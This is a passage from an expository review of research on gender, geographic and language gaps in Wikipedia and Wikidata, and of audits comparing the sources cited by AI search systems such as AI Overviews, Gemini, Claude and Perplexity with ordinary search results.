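| All ranks | 36.1% | 9.36% | 7.47% |

Among full professors, women were 53% more likely than men to have a biography. The overall difference was smaller because a larger share of women than men held junior posts, where almost nobody had a biography. Rank made a far bigger difference than gender. Full professors held about half of the posts but had 93% of the biographies.

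Research output is another baseline. Women with biographies had fewer publications and citations on average than men with biographies, and the researchers took this to mean that men now need a stronger record to get a page. The averages are weak evidence for this, because women in these departments publish less on average, and the same would probably be true of those with biographies even if the bar were equal. Comparing people with similar records is more convincing. When the team divided the professors into 13 groups by h-index, a measure that combines the number of papers with how often others cite them, women were more likely than men to have a biography in the nine highest groups. The h-index isn't a neutral baseline either, since women in academia often have heavier teaching loads and fewer research resources, which would lower their scores.

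Men in the census were significantly more likely to have a biography until 2018, and the difference reversed in 2022. The figures for past years are less certain because the census includes only people employed in 2024 and so omits professors who retired earlier. In *Women in blue?*, a review for Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper *The Signpost*, Bayer and Czarking0 find it plausible that work on Wikipedia itself caused the change. Editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. Without those 78, 5.7% of the women would have a biography, compared with 7.47% of the men. This calculation gives an upper limit on the project's direct effect, because other editors might have written some of those biographies anyway.

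Economists show a similar pattern. Venus (2024), in *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, found that women were 53% less likely than men to have an entry. The gap shrank to 9% when comparing economists with similar characteristics that might make them notable under Wikipedia's rules, so most of the original gap reflected differences in careers and recognition. The gap later closed, mainly because editors in gender-equality initiatives wrote more entries.

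In Germany, a 2026 survey of 1,839 professors by Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf also found an advantage for women. Bayer and Czarking0 report that the study's coefficient for women was 0.340 on a logarithmic scale, so women's odds of having a biography on German Wikipedia were about 40% higher than those of otherwise similar men. The effect appeared only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The study did not follow the professors over time or test whether editing campaigns were responsible.

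These results can't be extended to women in general. Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found that male academics were roughly twice as likely as female academics to have a biography, and Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar caution that other sciences may differ from biology. The results show that a deliberate campaign can reverse a gap within a profession while the total for the whole encyclopedia barely changes.

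### Places and languages

Editing campaigns have focused less on geographic gaps, which are probably larger. In 2014 Mark Graham and colleagues examined why some regions produce so little online content. They found that removing barriers to broadband was necessary but not sufficient for people to write more. Internet access has spread since, so their figures are mainly of historical interest, but Graham's later study of capital cities had similar results.

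*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) analysed entries for about 6.5 million people, downloaded in August 2026. Western Europe and North America have about 14% of the world's population but accounted for about 53% of the recorded citizenships. However, only 38% of the entries listed a citizenship. If editors fill in this field more often for Europeans than for others, the true imbalance is smaller.

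Missing entries could affect the birthplace results even more. Kronk classified 1.84 million birthplaces by population density and found that only 2.48% were rural, compared with 27.4% of the world's population. But another 508,270 people had recorded birthplaces that Kronk could not classify, usually because they had no map coordinates. Small villages are more likely than cities to lack coordinates. If all of these birthplaces were rural, the rural share would be 23.6%, close to the world figure. The actual share is probably in between. The method also used present-day population density, so a village that has since become a suburb counts as urban.

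The database recorded a sexual orientation for only 0.23% of people, and 75.5% of those people were not heterosexual. Editors seem to record orientation mainly when it differs from what they assume. An agent that counted only the completed entries would conclude that most people are not heterosexual.

Women were 28.71% of the people whose gender was recorded in Kronk's data, but only about 23% of everyone in it, because a fifth had no gender recorded. *Quantifying the Gap* (Zhang and Terveen, 2021) had put the share of women below 22%. If the earlier study divided by everyone, most of the apparent rise to 28.71% comes from using a different denominator.

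Language gaps are easier to see in Wikidata, where each person can have a name, called a label, and a short description in any number of languages.

| Language | People with a label | People with a description |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 41.5% | 19.8% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

These numbers are best treated as approximate, because the figure in the paper's abstract for items with non-English descriptions, 18.2%, cannot be right if German alone covered 44.5%. The order of the languages is still informative. German has far fewer speakers than Hindi but more than five times as many descriptions. A few active editors or one large data import can greatly raise a language's coverage. Czech accounted for 7.4% of the entries for languages people speak or write, although Czech speakers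 are about 0.15% of the world's population.

### What a count of articles misses

Wikipedia can cover two people unequally even when both have a biography. Ladyzhensky's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes a study by Isabelle Langrock and Sandra González-Bailón of more than 11,000 biographies. Volunteers created or edited about 3,000 of them at group editing events, called edit-a-thons, run by two organizations that promote women artists and scientists. Those biographies were longer and had more views than those of men or of other women. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar similarly found that women biologists' biographies were longer than those of men with the same h-index.

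The edit-a-thon biographies had fewer infoboxes, the panels that summarise key facts and link to related articles. Women also appeared less often in articles about other subjects, such as their institutions or mentors, so a reader who followed links from a random article was less likely to reach them. About 20% of Wikipedia's traffic comes through such links. This would have little effect on an agent that searches for a woman by name, but one that starts from a university's article and follows its links might never find her.

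Links can also provide evidence about how editors choose subjects. If men with few connections to other famous people get biographies but similar women do not, the women with biographies will have more connections on average than the men. *Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* found this pattern among historical figures covered in several languages, which suggests a higher bar for women, although the difference was narrowing. This does not contradict Langrock and González-Bailón, who studied mostly artists and scientists and asked how easily readers could reach their biographies.

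A count taken on one day also misses articles that editors have deleted. Any editor can nominate an article for deletion, and others then discuss whether to keep it. In *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi analysed more than 20,000 nominated biographies, interviewed editors and observed edit-a-thons. In April 2017, women were the subjects of 17% of biographies but 41% of those nominated for deletion. Tripodi concluded that among subjects who met Wikipedia's criteria, editors questioned women's notability more often than men's.

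The Signpost (2021) replied that a disparity like this is evidence of gender bias only if the analysis accounts for other differences between the articles. Age is one plausible difference, because women's share of new biographies is higher than their share of old ones and editors may scrutinise new articles more. Tripodi's comparison relied partly on biographies that were nominated for deletion and then kept, but a high survival rate could also mean that women's biographies have more people defending them. Gray's *Gender and deletion on Wikipedia* (2019) found a gender difference among older articles, but it had mostly disappeared among articles from the previous couple of years. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) reports that several later studies again found more nominations for women, but that it was unclear how and when the difference arose. There is therefore fairly good evidence that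 women's biographies are nominated at a higher rate, but weaker evidence that prejudice among editors is the cause.

Wikipedia's sourcing rules reproduce gaps in other media. A subject normally needs significant coverage in reliable, independent sources to get an article, so an important person journalists have ignored may not qualify. Donna Strickland had no biography when she won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2018, because an editor had earlier decided she did not meet the criteria. In the German survey, the number of papers or awards a professor had did not predict whether they had a biography, while the number of press articles about them had a small positive effect. Places without a local newspaper have the same disadvantage, which also affects AI search on local affairs.

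Wikipedia editors sometimes judge notability by how much a web search turns up. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi found in *“Too Soon” to Count?* that this test predicted which white male academics kept their pages, but that editors deleted the pages of women and people of colour more often even when their online presence was equal. Relying on searches could also create a feedback loop. If a search engine lacks pages about someone, editors are less likely to keep that person's biography, and the search engine then has one fewer page to return.

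### How a gap could reach an agent

In the simplest case, a person has no page for the agent to find. Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest US biologists for a conference panel, and the agent uses only Wikipedia biographies. It would choose from a pool that is 41% women, although women hold 36% of the posts in the census. Assistant professors hold 23% of the posts but have only 9 of the 475 biographies, so they would be almost absent from the pool. An agent that also searched university staff pages could avoid most of this distortion. The effect on an agent's suggestions is a prediction, because the studies of professors measured who has a biography but did not run agents.

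A thin page may be harder for an agent to notice than a missing one, because the search appears to have succeeded. Selvam and Ghosh found that their agent tried to open only about one page per question, so a short biography could be all it reads about someone. Researchers have measured articles' length, links and infoboxes, but we can't tell from these measurements whether an agent that finds a thin page searches further or treats the missing details as unimportant.

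An agent may also search in the wrong language. If a Tanzanian poet has an article only in Swahili, an English query that describes her work may not find it. Wikidata's labels and descriptions give a rough idea of how often this could happen, but do not show which languages agents search in. A model could in principle translate the query and search again, which would be harder for a person who reads only English.

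How much these gaps matter depends on how often agents use Wikipedia. Kronk states that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited or paraphrased Wikipedia in 58% of definitional and factual queries, in an analysis of more than 5,000 prompts. This figure comes from *Study: Do LLMs Prefer Wikipedia?* (2026), by A. Tange, which the company Magna AI published, and not from the Wikidata audit. It covers questions that an encyclopedia is well suited to answer and would probably be lower for product recommendations or recent news. It also counts paraphrases, which a model can produce from memory or from one of the many websites that copy Wikipedia, without opening Wikipedia itself.

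Pew Research Center bases its statement about Google on its own July 2025 study of Google users. That statement concerns results shown to people, which may differ from what a search tool returns to an agent. Pew's statement about training, based on a 2023 *Washington Post* investigation, concerns what a model learned before it searched, which better search results might not correct.

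## Audits of the sources that AI search systems cite

An AI search system is a public product, such as ChatGPT with search, that answers a query in prose and cites web pages. Google's AI Overviews places a written answer above the ordinary results, so researchers can compare the pages it cites with the pages Google ranks highest. Since late 2025, several teams have made such comparisons with thousands of queries. They agree that AI search mostly cites different pages from the top ordinary results, but disagree about whether the cited pages are better.

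### What domain overlap measures

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, used 1,000 ranking queries, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones", on ten consumer topics. For each query, the researchers listed the websites in Google's top ten results and those each AI system cited. Domain overlap is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number of different sites on the two lists combined.

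The sites GPT-4o cited overlapped with Google's results by about 4% on average. For example, if Google's ten results for "best running shoes" come from ten sites, and an AI system cites four sites, one of which is among those ten, the two lists contain 13 different sites and the overlap is 1/13, or 7.7%. The average would be about 4% if this happened for half of all queries and the lists shared no sites for the other half.

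| AI system | Average overlap with Google's top ten | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% | 14.3% |

These percentages can make the lists seem more different than they are. If all four sites in the example had been among Google's ten, the overlap would have been only 40%. Two lists of nine sites that share three have an overlap of 3/15, or 20%, even though each list has a third of its sites in common with the other.

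### How much AI search differs from ordinary search

Product rankings are an unusual kind of query, but studies with broader sets of queries also found low overlap. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) sent 4,706 queries about politics, science, shopping and other topics to AI Overviews, Gemini, Perplexity's Sonar and two versions of GPT-4o, and collected Google's top 100 results for comparison. Sonar cited an average of 14 pages per query, while GPT-4o averaged less than one when it could choose whether to search.

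*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI systems with Google and Bing. Most of the 55,936 queries were trending search terms or questions Google suggested for them. The AI systems cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the traditional engines returned 10.3.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with AI Overviews and Gemini on 14,212 queries and found low overlap. Google runs all three, so differences between companies cannot explain the result. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026, and 96.4%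 produced an overview.

| Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sites AI Overviews cited from outside Google's top ten | 53% |
| Xu and colleagues | Sites AI Overviews cited from outside Google's top ten | 52% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google's top five results that AI Overviews did not cite | 56% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Overlap of pages between AI Overviews and Google's first page | 18% |
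| Grossman and colleagues | Overlap of pages between Gemini and Google's first page | 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sites that only AI systems returned, across all queries | 37% |

The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. The 37% figure comes from pooling all queries and counting each site once, however often it appeared. The two studies that used nearly the same measure got almost the same result, though they were about six months apart and used very different queries. Many of the sites AI Overviews cite also rank far down Google's results or don't appear in them. Kirsten and colleagues found that 27% were outside the top 100.

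Google and Bing also return very different results. Grossman and colleagues measured this with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. Google and Bing scored 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries, while Google's results and AI Overviews scored 0.23 on the full benchmark. Switching from Google to Bing would therefore change the sources a user sees at least as much as switching from Google's results to AI Overviews. Some of ChatGPT's low overlap may arise because it uses a different search provider from Google.

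### Stability across repeated runs

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an AI search system may cite different pages each time it answers the same query. Grossman and colleagues sent 100 queries twice at the same time, from the same place and type of device. The two lists of pages overlapped by 78% for ordinary Google search, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini. If the two lists were equally long, about 88%, 80% and 63% of the pages in each list also appeared in the other. Chance therefore cannot explain why AI Overviews and Google's first page overlap by only 18%.

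Small changes in wording affected AI Overviews more than Google's ordinary results or Gemini. The same team reworded 200 queries without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "what is" with "what's". For AI Overviews, the rank-biased overlap between the sources for the original and reworded queries was 0.49, compared with 0.69 when the same query was run twice. The overlap fell less for Google's ordinary results, from 0.86 to 0.74, and barely changed for Gemini. When the sources changed more, the text of the answer tended to change more too.

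The web also changes over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the pages AI Overviews cited overlapped with the earlier set by only 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary search. The topics the answers covered stayed largely the same.

An AI search system's conclusion can also change when a question is repeated. The team asked questions that a system could answer with yes, no or something in between, then asked them again five minutes later. With randomness set to its minimum where possible, the answer changed category for 9% of questions with GPT-4o when search was optional and for 27% with Sonar. AI Overviews first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later that it does. Answers can also be inconsistent within a single results page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu,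 Baumann and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,508 queries about pregnancy and baby care. When Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, a highlighted passage from one web page, the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

Variation in citations between runs matters less for averages over thousands of queries than for the results of a single query. If an auditor runs a question once and the AI system doesn't cite a certain newspaper, that is weak evidence of how often the system cites it.

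### Which kinds of source gain and lose

AI search systems cite social media less often than ordinary search engines return it. In Xu and colleagues' study, sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit supplied 14.2% of the pages AI Overviews cited and 49.9% of the links on Google's first page. Chen and colleagues found that, across 300 queries about consumer electronics, social and community sites made up 34% of Google's sources, 8% of GPT-4o's and 1% of Claude's. Independent media and review sites made up 65% of Claude's sources and 41% of Google's. An agent that used a similar mix of sources to Claude's would rely on professional reviewers and rarely read what ordinary owners say about a product.

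Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were also significantly less likely than ordinary search to return government and education sites, and more likely to return Google's own sites. On health questions, AI Overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic and government sources, such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service.

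The cited pages also tend to be newer than Google's results. Chen and colleagues found that the median page about consumer electronics was 62 to 90 days old for the three AI systems they tested and 130 days old for Google. For cars, the median was 148 to 217 days for the AI systems and 493 days for Google. However, they could find a date for only 44% of Google's pages about cars, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

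The studies disagree about whether AI search cites popular websites more often than ordinary search does. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries in total, and found that AI search linked more often to the 1,000 most visited sites. Other teams found the opposite, but the differences were often small. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the top 1,000 sites supplied 37.8% of Google's results and 36.5% of AI Overviews' citations. The gap was wider for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues found that most AI systems cited less popular sites than Google, but that ChatGPT did not. The studies may therefore disagree partly because they looked at different systems and list positions, but that doesn't explain why Aral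 and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to popular sites more often than ordinary search did.

### Baidu, Google and the language of the query

Most of these audits used English queries. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) translated 500 real English queries into Chinese and sent both versions to Google and to Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Baidu produced an AI answer for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, so the team left Baidu's English answers out of its comparison of sources.

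Baidu's citations were much more concentrated than Google's in Chinese, with a Gini coefficient of 0.895 compared with 0.500. One site supplied 27.1% of Baidu's references, and Baidu's own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer site were among the sites it cited most. An agent that used Baidu would therefore depend heavily on material that Baidu hosts.

The Chinese answers from Baidu and Google had a domain overlap of 3.2%. This figure is not comparable with the 4% for GPT-4o, because Li and colleagues pooled the sites from all queries before comparing them. The pooled lists also differed greatly in length. The published overlaps imply that Baidu cited 443 different sites, while Google cited 2,843 in Chinese and 2,677 in English. Even if Google's Chinese answers had cited every one of Baidu's sites, the overlap would have been only 16%.

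Of the 443 sites that Baidu cited, Google also cited 103 (23%) in its Chinese answers and 25 (6%) in its English ones. The language of the query thus seems to have a large effect on which sources a user sees, even when the company is the same. The answers were fairly similar in meaning by an automatic measure, but that measure cannot show whether they agreed on the facts.

### Whether the cited sources are more credible

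Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones than ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues found that the sources AI systems cited were neither more nor less credible overall. But in Xu and colleagues' study, sites cited in AI Overviews had an average credibility score of 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page of search results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the health pages AI Overviews cited did worse than Google's top five results on four of six criteria.

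Differences in rating systems are unlikely to be the main reason that Xu and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier study by Aral and colleagues, though Xu and colleagues suspected they were. Aral and colleagues had used Media Bias/Fact Check, whose broad categories can put a rigorous newspaper and a partisan one in the same group. Xu and colleagues used a finer score that combines several sets of ratings. But when they repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check, AI Overviews still scored higher. AI Overviews also scored higher on one of two other ratings, and the other showed no significant difference.

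Differences in topic do not explain much either. Sports made up 51% of Xu and colleagues' queries, but AI Overviews had the higher average score in all 19 categories, including health. The form of the query might matter more. Agnoli and colleagues used detailed patient questions with a median length of 31 words, rather than trending searches.

Google's system also changed between the studies. According to the trade publication Search Engine Journal, Google moved AI Overviews to its Gemini 3 model in January 2026, after Aral and colleagues had collected their data and before Xu and colleagues began. If the quality of the sources improved then, that could explain why these two studies differ. But the less favourable health results came from September 2026, so dates alone could explain all three results only if the quality of the sources rose and then fell within a year.

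The best explanation is that the teams used different sets of links for comparison. Xu and colleagues found an average of about 32 links on Google's first page, half of them to social platforms. When they compared AI Overviews with only the links near the top, the advantage disappeared.

| Links from Google's first page | Average score of those links | Average score of AI Overviews' sources | Difference |
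|---|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 | −0.037 |
| First three | 0.753 | 0.736 | −0.017 |
| First five | 0.740 | 0.734 | −0.006 |
| First ten | 0.696 | 0.730 | +0.034 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 | +0.110 |

Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the first five results and left out videos, so their finding is much closer to Xu and colleagues' than it first appears. The same explanation would account for Aral and colleagues' result if their ordinary results contained few social media links, which seems likely. Comparing against the top results is also more relevant to agents, because they open few pages.

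Some of the disagreement comes from what the ratings measure. Agnoli and colleagues scored each page on visible signs of quality, such as a qualified author, references and dates, but a page can have all of these and still be wrong. Xu and colleagues used ratings for news sites, which may not detect a shift from a government health page to a commercial one. Those ratings covered only 60% of the pages AI Overviews cited and 49% of the links on the first page of results. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia accounted for nearly a third of all rated appearances and scored slightly below the middle of the scale. A system that cited Wikipedia often, as Gemini did, would get a low score even if the articles were accurate.

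### Whether the sources support the answer

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The check did not cover social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%.

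The results for health are hard to reconcile. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements, after correcting for their software's errors. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page an overview cited, a more lenient test than checking the citations attached to each statement. The two teams also used different software and very different questions, and Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews. The true rate for ordinary health searches may well lie between the two figures.

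Better sources would not necessarily fix this problem. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of how well they supported the claims. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the text.

### Citation of machine-written pages

The experiments with dense retrieval showed that research rankers can learn to rank machine-written text above human-written text. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in AI Overviews, using queries about subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written pages, even among pages at the same rank in the search results.

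Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not in the search results the team had retrieved, so Google's visible ranking is probably not the main cause. The model might be biased towards machine-written text, or Google might run further searches that return more of it. Machine-written pages might also answer common questions more directly, and the model could be citing them for that reason. Auditors usually have to infer from the text whether a machine wrote a page, and mistakes could also affect the result.

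### The range of claims in an answer

An answer could cite unusual sources and still repeat the same few points as other answers. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of claims that 27 language models made about 155 topics. They gave each model 200 differently worded requests per topic, split the answers into separate claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. Their baseline was the text of the top 40 Google results for each topic.

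The team measured variety with Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to count species. It equals exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each distinct claim's share of the total. If a model makes four claims equally often, the result is 4. If one claim makes up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the result is 2.6, meaning the model's output is about as varied as 2.6 equally frequent claims.

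Every model scored lower than web search. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports scores of 2,621 for the most varied model and 3,110 for search, so the model scored 15.7% lower. The article's figure of 18.7% is the same gap as a percentage of the model's score. The true gap is probably larger, because the 40 pages captured a smaller share of what the web contains on each topic than the model samples captured of the models' output.

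Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, and small models more than large ones. Giving the models passages from Google's top 20 results also increased variety, which suggests that searching can partly offset the narrowness of what a model has learned. The increase was greater for topics about the United States, where the search results were more varied, than for topics about some other countries. Gaps in the web's coverage can therefore limit how much searching helps.

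These results don't show that one chatbot answer contains less than one page of search results. Kirsten and colleagues came closer to testing this, and found that AI answers covered 71% to 78% of the main concepts on a query, while the titles and snippets of Google's top ten results covered 78%. Concepts are much broader than claims, so two answers can cover the same concepts and make different claims about them. The variety score also doesn't measure accuracy, since a false claim raises it as much as a true one.

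A single answer can still hide disagreement that a list of results would show. For questions with yes, no or mixed answers, Kirsten and colleagues found that 74% of the AI answers took one side. Google's top ten results all gave the same answer, whether yes, no or mixed, for only 16% of the questions.

### What citations cannot reveal

None of these audits can record the pages that the model saw but didn't cite. Suppose an AI search system answers a question about the minimum wage and cites three newspapers but no academic studies. The search may have returned no studies, or the model may have seen studies in the results and not opened them, or it may have read them and cited the newspapers instead. The citations would be the same in all three cases, but only the first would be a bias of the search engine.

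Overlap with Google's first page can be low even when the model follows the search ranking. Google can split a user's query into several related ones and cite pages that appear often across their results, according to an analysis by the marketing software company Ahrefs that Search Engine Journal describes. A page outside the top 100 for the user's own words could then be the first result for one of the related queries. Zhang and colleagues found that when AI systems cited a site that was also in Google's results, its most common position there was first, which is some evidence that ranking still matters. But, as with people's clicks, this finding doesn't separate the effect of position from that of quality.

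*The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) analyzed search logs and citations and found that in 15.6% of answers, the model had search available but did not appear to use it, and that 30% of answers had no citations. In Zhang and colleagues' data, Grok cited no websites in 82% of its answers. Any lean in such answers could come entirely from what the model learned in training. Some of the studies also queried models through developer interfaces, which may not behave like the public products.

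Outside information occasionally lets a citation audit identify the cause of a pattern. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including *The New York Times*, Reuters and *Nature*, although Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews both returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had used a robots.txt setting to opt out of having Google use their pages to train Gemini or support its answers. The publishers' choice therefore explains the missing citations much better than a model bias against newspapers would. AI Overviews also cited sites with this setting less often than ordinary search returned them, even though the setting does not apply to AI Overviews, and the study could not establish why.

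To distinguish the other possible causes, auditors would need records of each search, its results and the pages the model opened. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies examine such records, and note that Grok and some other systems have begun to show some of their search steps.

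## Audits of AI search on news, politics and local affairs

A question about a city council or a congressional race may have only a few relevant pages, so whoever wrote them can strongly influence the answer. Several audits have therefore looked separately at the news outlets and political sites that AI search systems use.

In one of the earliest audits, *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*, Li and Sinnamon (2024) sent 48 common Canadian search queries about climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media from Canada to Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week in June 2023. The citations leaned strongly American, with US sources receiving 65% of the 3,448 total. Academic publishers received 3.0%, while businesses received 17.9% overall and at least 40% on alternative energy, where some of the cited companies sold that energy. About 81%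 of the answers supported the viewpoint expressed in the query. Both products have changed greatly since then. The audit also did not compare the answers with ordinary search results, so it could not show whether the systems increased the American lean of the English-language web or only reproduced it.

### Local news in Latin America

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI search with ordinary search on the same news questions. The University of Oxford team used GDELT, the news database that Trielli and Diakopoulos had used as a baseline, to find events from April and May 2025. For each of nine countries, they selected the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned events, excluding any with fewer than five mentions. After removing events that did not belong to the country, they had 1,901 in total.

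A language model turned each event into a question and translated it into Spanish, Portuguese or French. The researchers then sent the questions to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four language models with web search, making 49,207 requests in all. They varied the question's language and the user's location separately, which gave four types of user.

To measure how much of the news was domestic, the team assigned each news site to a country. They used the ending of its web address, such as .br for Brazil, then its registration record, then the location of most of its visitors. They also checked by hand the 500 most common news sites, which made up 84.3% of the news sources. This method identifies where a site is based but not who did the reporting. Columbia Journalism Review found that AI search tools cite syndicated and copied versions of articles. So a Reuters story reprinted on a Lima newspaper's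 site would count as Peruvian, while a story by Reuters' Lima staff on Reuters' own site would count as foreign.

For local users, who searched from the event's country in its own language, 41.3% of the news that search engines returned was domestic. All four models returned a smaller domestic share. The table shows how many percentage points each model's domestic share was above or below the search engines' average.

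| User | Location and language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Event's country, local language | −9.2 | −3.6 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | United States, local language | −4.1 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | Event's country, English | +1.0 | +5.9 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | United States, English | −0.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

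The reduction in domestic news for local users is clear, but the other results are inconsistent. The differences for GPT-4o mini with diaspora users and for Claude with tourists and foreigners could be zero, and GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than the search engines did when people asked in English. Google returned less domestic news than Bing or Yahoo. Compared with Google alone, GPT-4o mini showed no significant reduction even for local users.

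The 41.3% figure is less reliable than the differences between systems. Five of eight sample questions in the paper are about events that took place mainly outside the country the question is listed under. One listed under Mexico is about Kentucky Derby celebrations in the Quad Cities, on the border of Iowa and Illinois. If the sample is typical, search engines probably return more local news about local events than the 41.3% figure indicates. The differences between systems should be less affected, because every system received the same questions.

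Domestic news was scarcest in countries with few registered websites. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries for which every search engine and model drew more than half of its news from domestic outlets. Part of the shortfall is therefore a coverage bias that switching search engines or models could not remove.

The team also measured how often the same outlets recurred. Suppose we pick two of a system's answers at random, then one news outlet from each. If they match 5% of the time, the effective number of outlets is 1/0.05 = 20, because the answers overlap as much as if they drew evenly on 20 outlets. The figures below are for questions about a single country.

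| System | Local users | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 |
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 |

For foreigners asking in English, every model drew on a narrower set of outlets than any search engine did. For local users, Grok and Claude drew on a wider set than Google. Someone in Bogotá who switched from Google to Grok would see more varied outlets, though probably a smaller share of Colombian ones.

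### Amplifying a bias or passing it on

Kerche and colleagues conclude that AI search can amplify the geographic bias of ordinary search. The conclusion fits users' experience, since local users got less domestic news from the models than from the average search engine. But this difference does not show that the models themselves favoured foreign outlets.

For Claude, Grok and Perplexity, the researchers counted every page that the search returned, whether or not the answer cited it. The lower domestic share must therefore come from the search provider, the location settings or the queries the models wrote, rather than from the models' choice of what to cite. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers could see only the cited pages, so its smaller reduction could have arisen at any stage.

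The search provider is a plausible cause, because a model may not use any of the three engines in the comparison. Anthropic appears to use the search engine Brave for Claude, according to a TechCrunch report cited by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Providers can differ greatly. In Peru, the domestic share of Google's results differed from that of the other engines by more than 20 points, more than any of the average gaps between models and search engines. A model that faithfully passed on results from a provider with little Peruvian news would appear in this comparison to have amplified the bias.

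When the question stayed in the local language but the user's location moved to the United States, the gap shrank for Claude and Perplexity and disappeared for the other two. This also counts against a general preference for foreign outlets, which should lower the domestic share for every type of user. The gap may arise because search engines use a person's location more than the models' search tools do. Perplexity, which did not seem to adapt its results to location at all, had the largest gap for local users.

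Researchers could test these explanations with the search provider's results for both the user's question and the model's own queries. Such data may become easier to get in Europe, because the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, which gives approved researchers a right to request data from OpenAI. Even without that data, new tests would be useful because GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and current systems may search quite differently.

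Audits elsewhere have found a similar bias towards large English-speaking countries. Before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election, Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot the same questions in five languages. Copilot relied heavily on British and American sources in all five, according to Yang's summary of the study in a paper on news citations. Within the United States, Finn, Bell and colleagues found that generative AI's answers about elections tend to skew towards the national level, much as national outlets tend to rank first in ordinary Google results for local topics.

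### Which news outlets AI search systems cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used questions from real users instead of ones written by researchers. The questions came from AI Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. Its 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 contained 366,087 citations, of which 9.0% were to news outlets.

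| Company | News outlets cited | Share of news citations going to the top 20 | Gini coefficient | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
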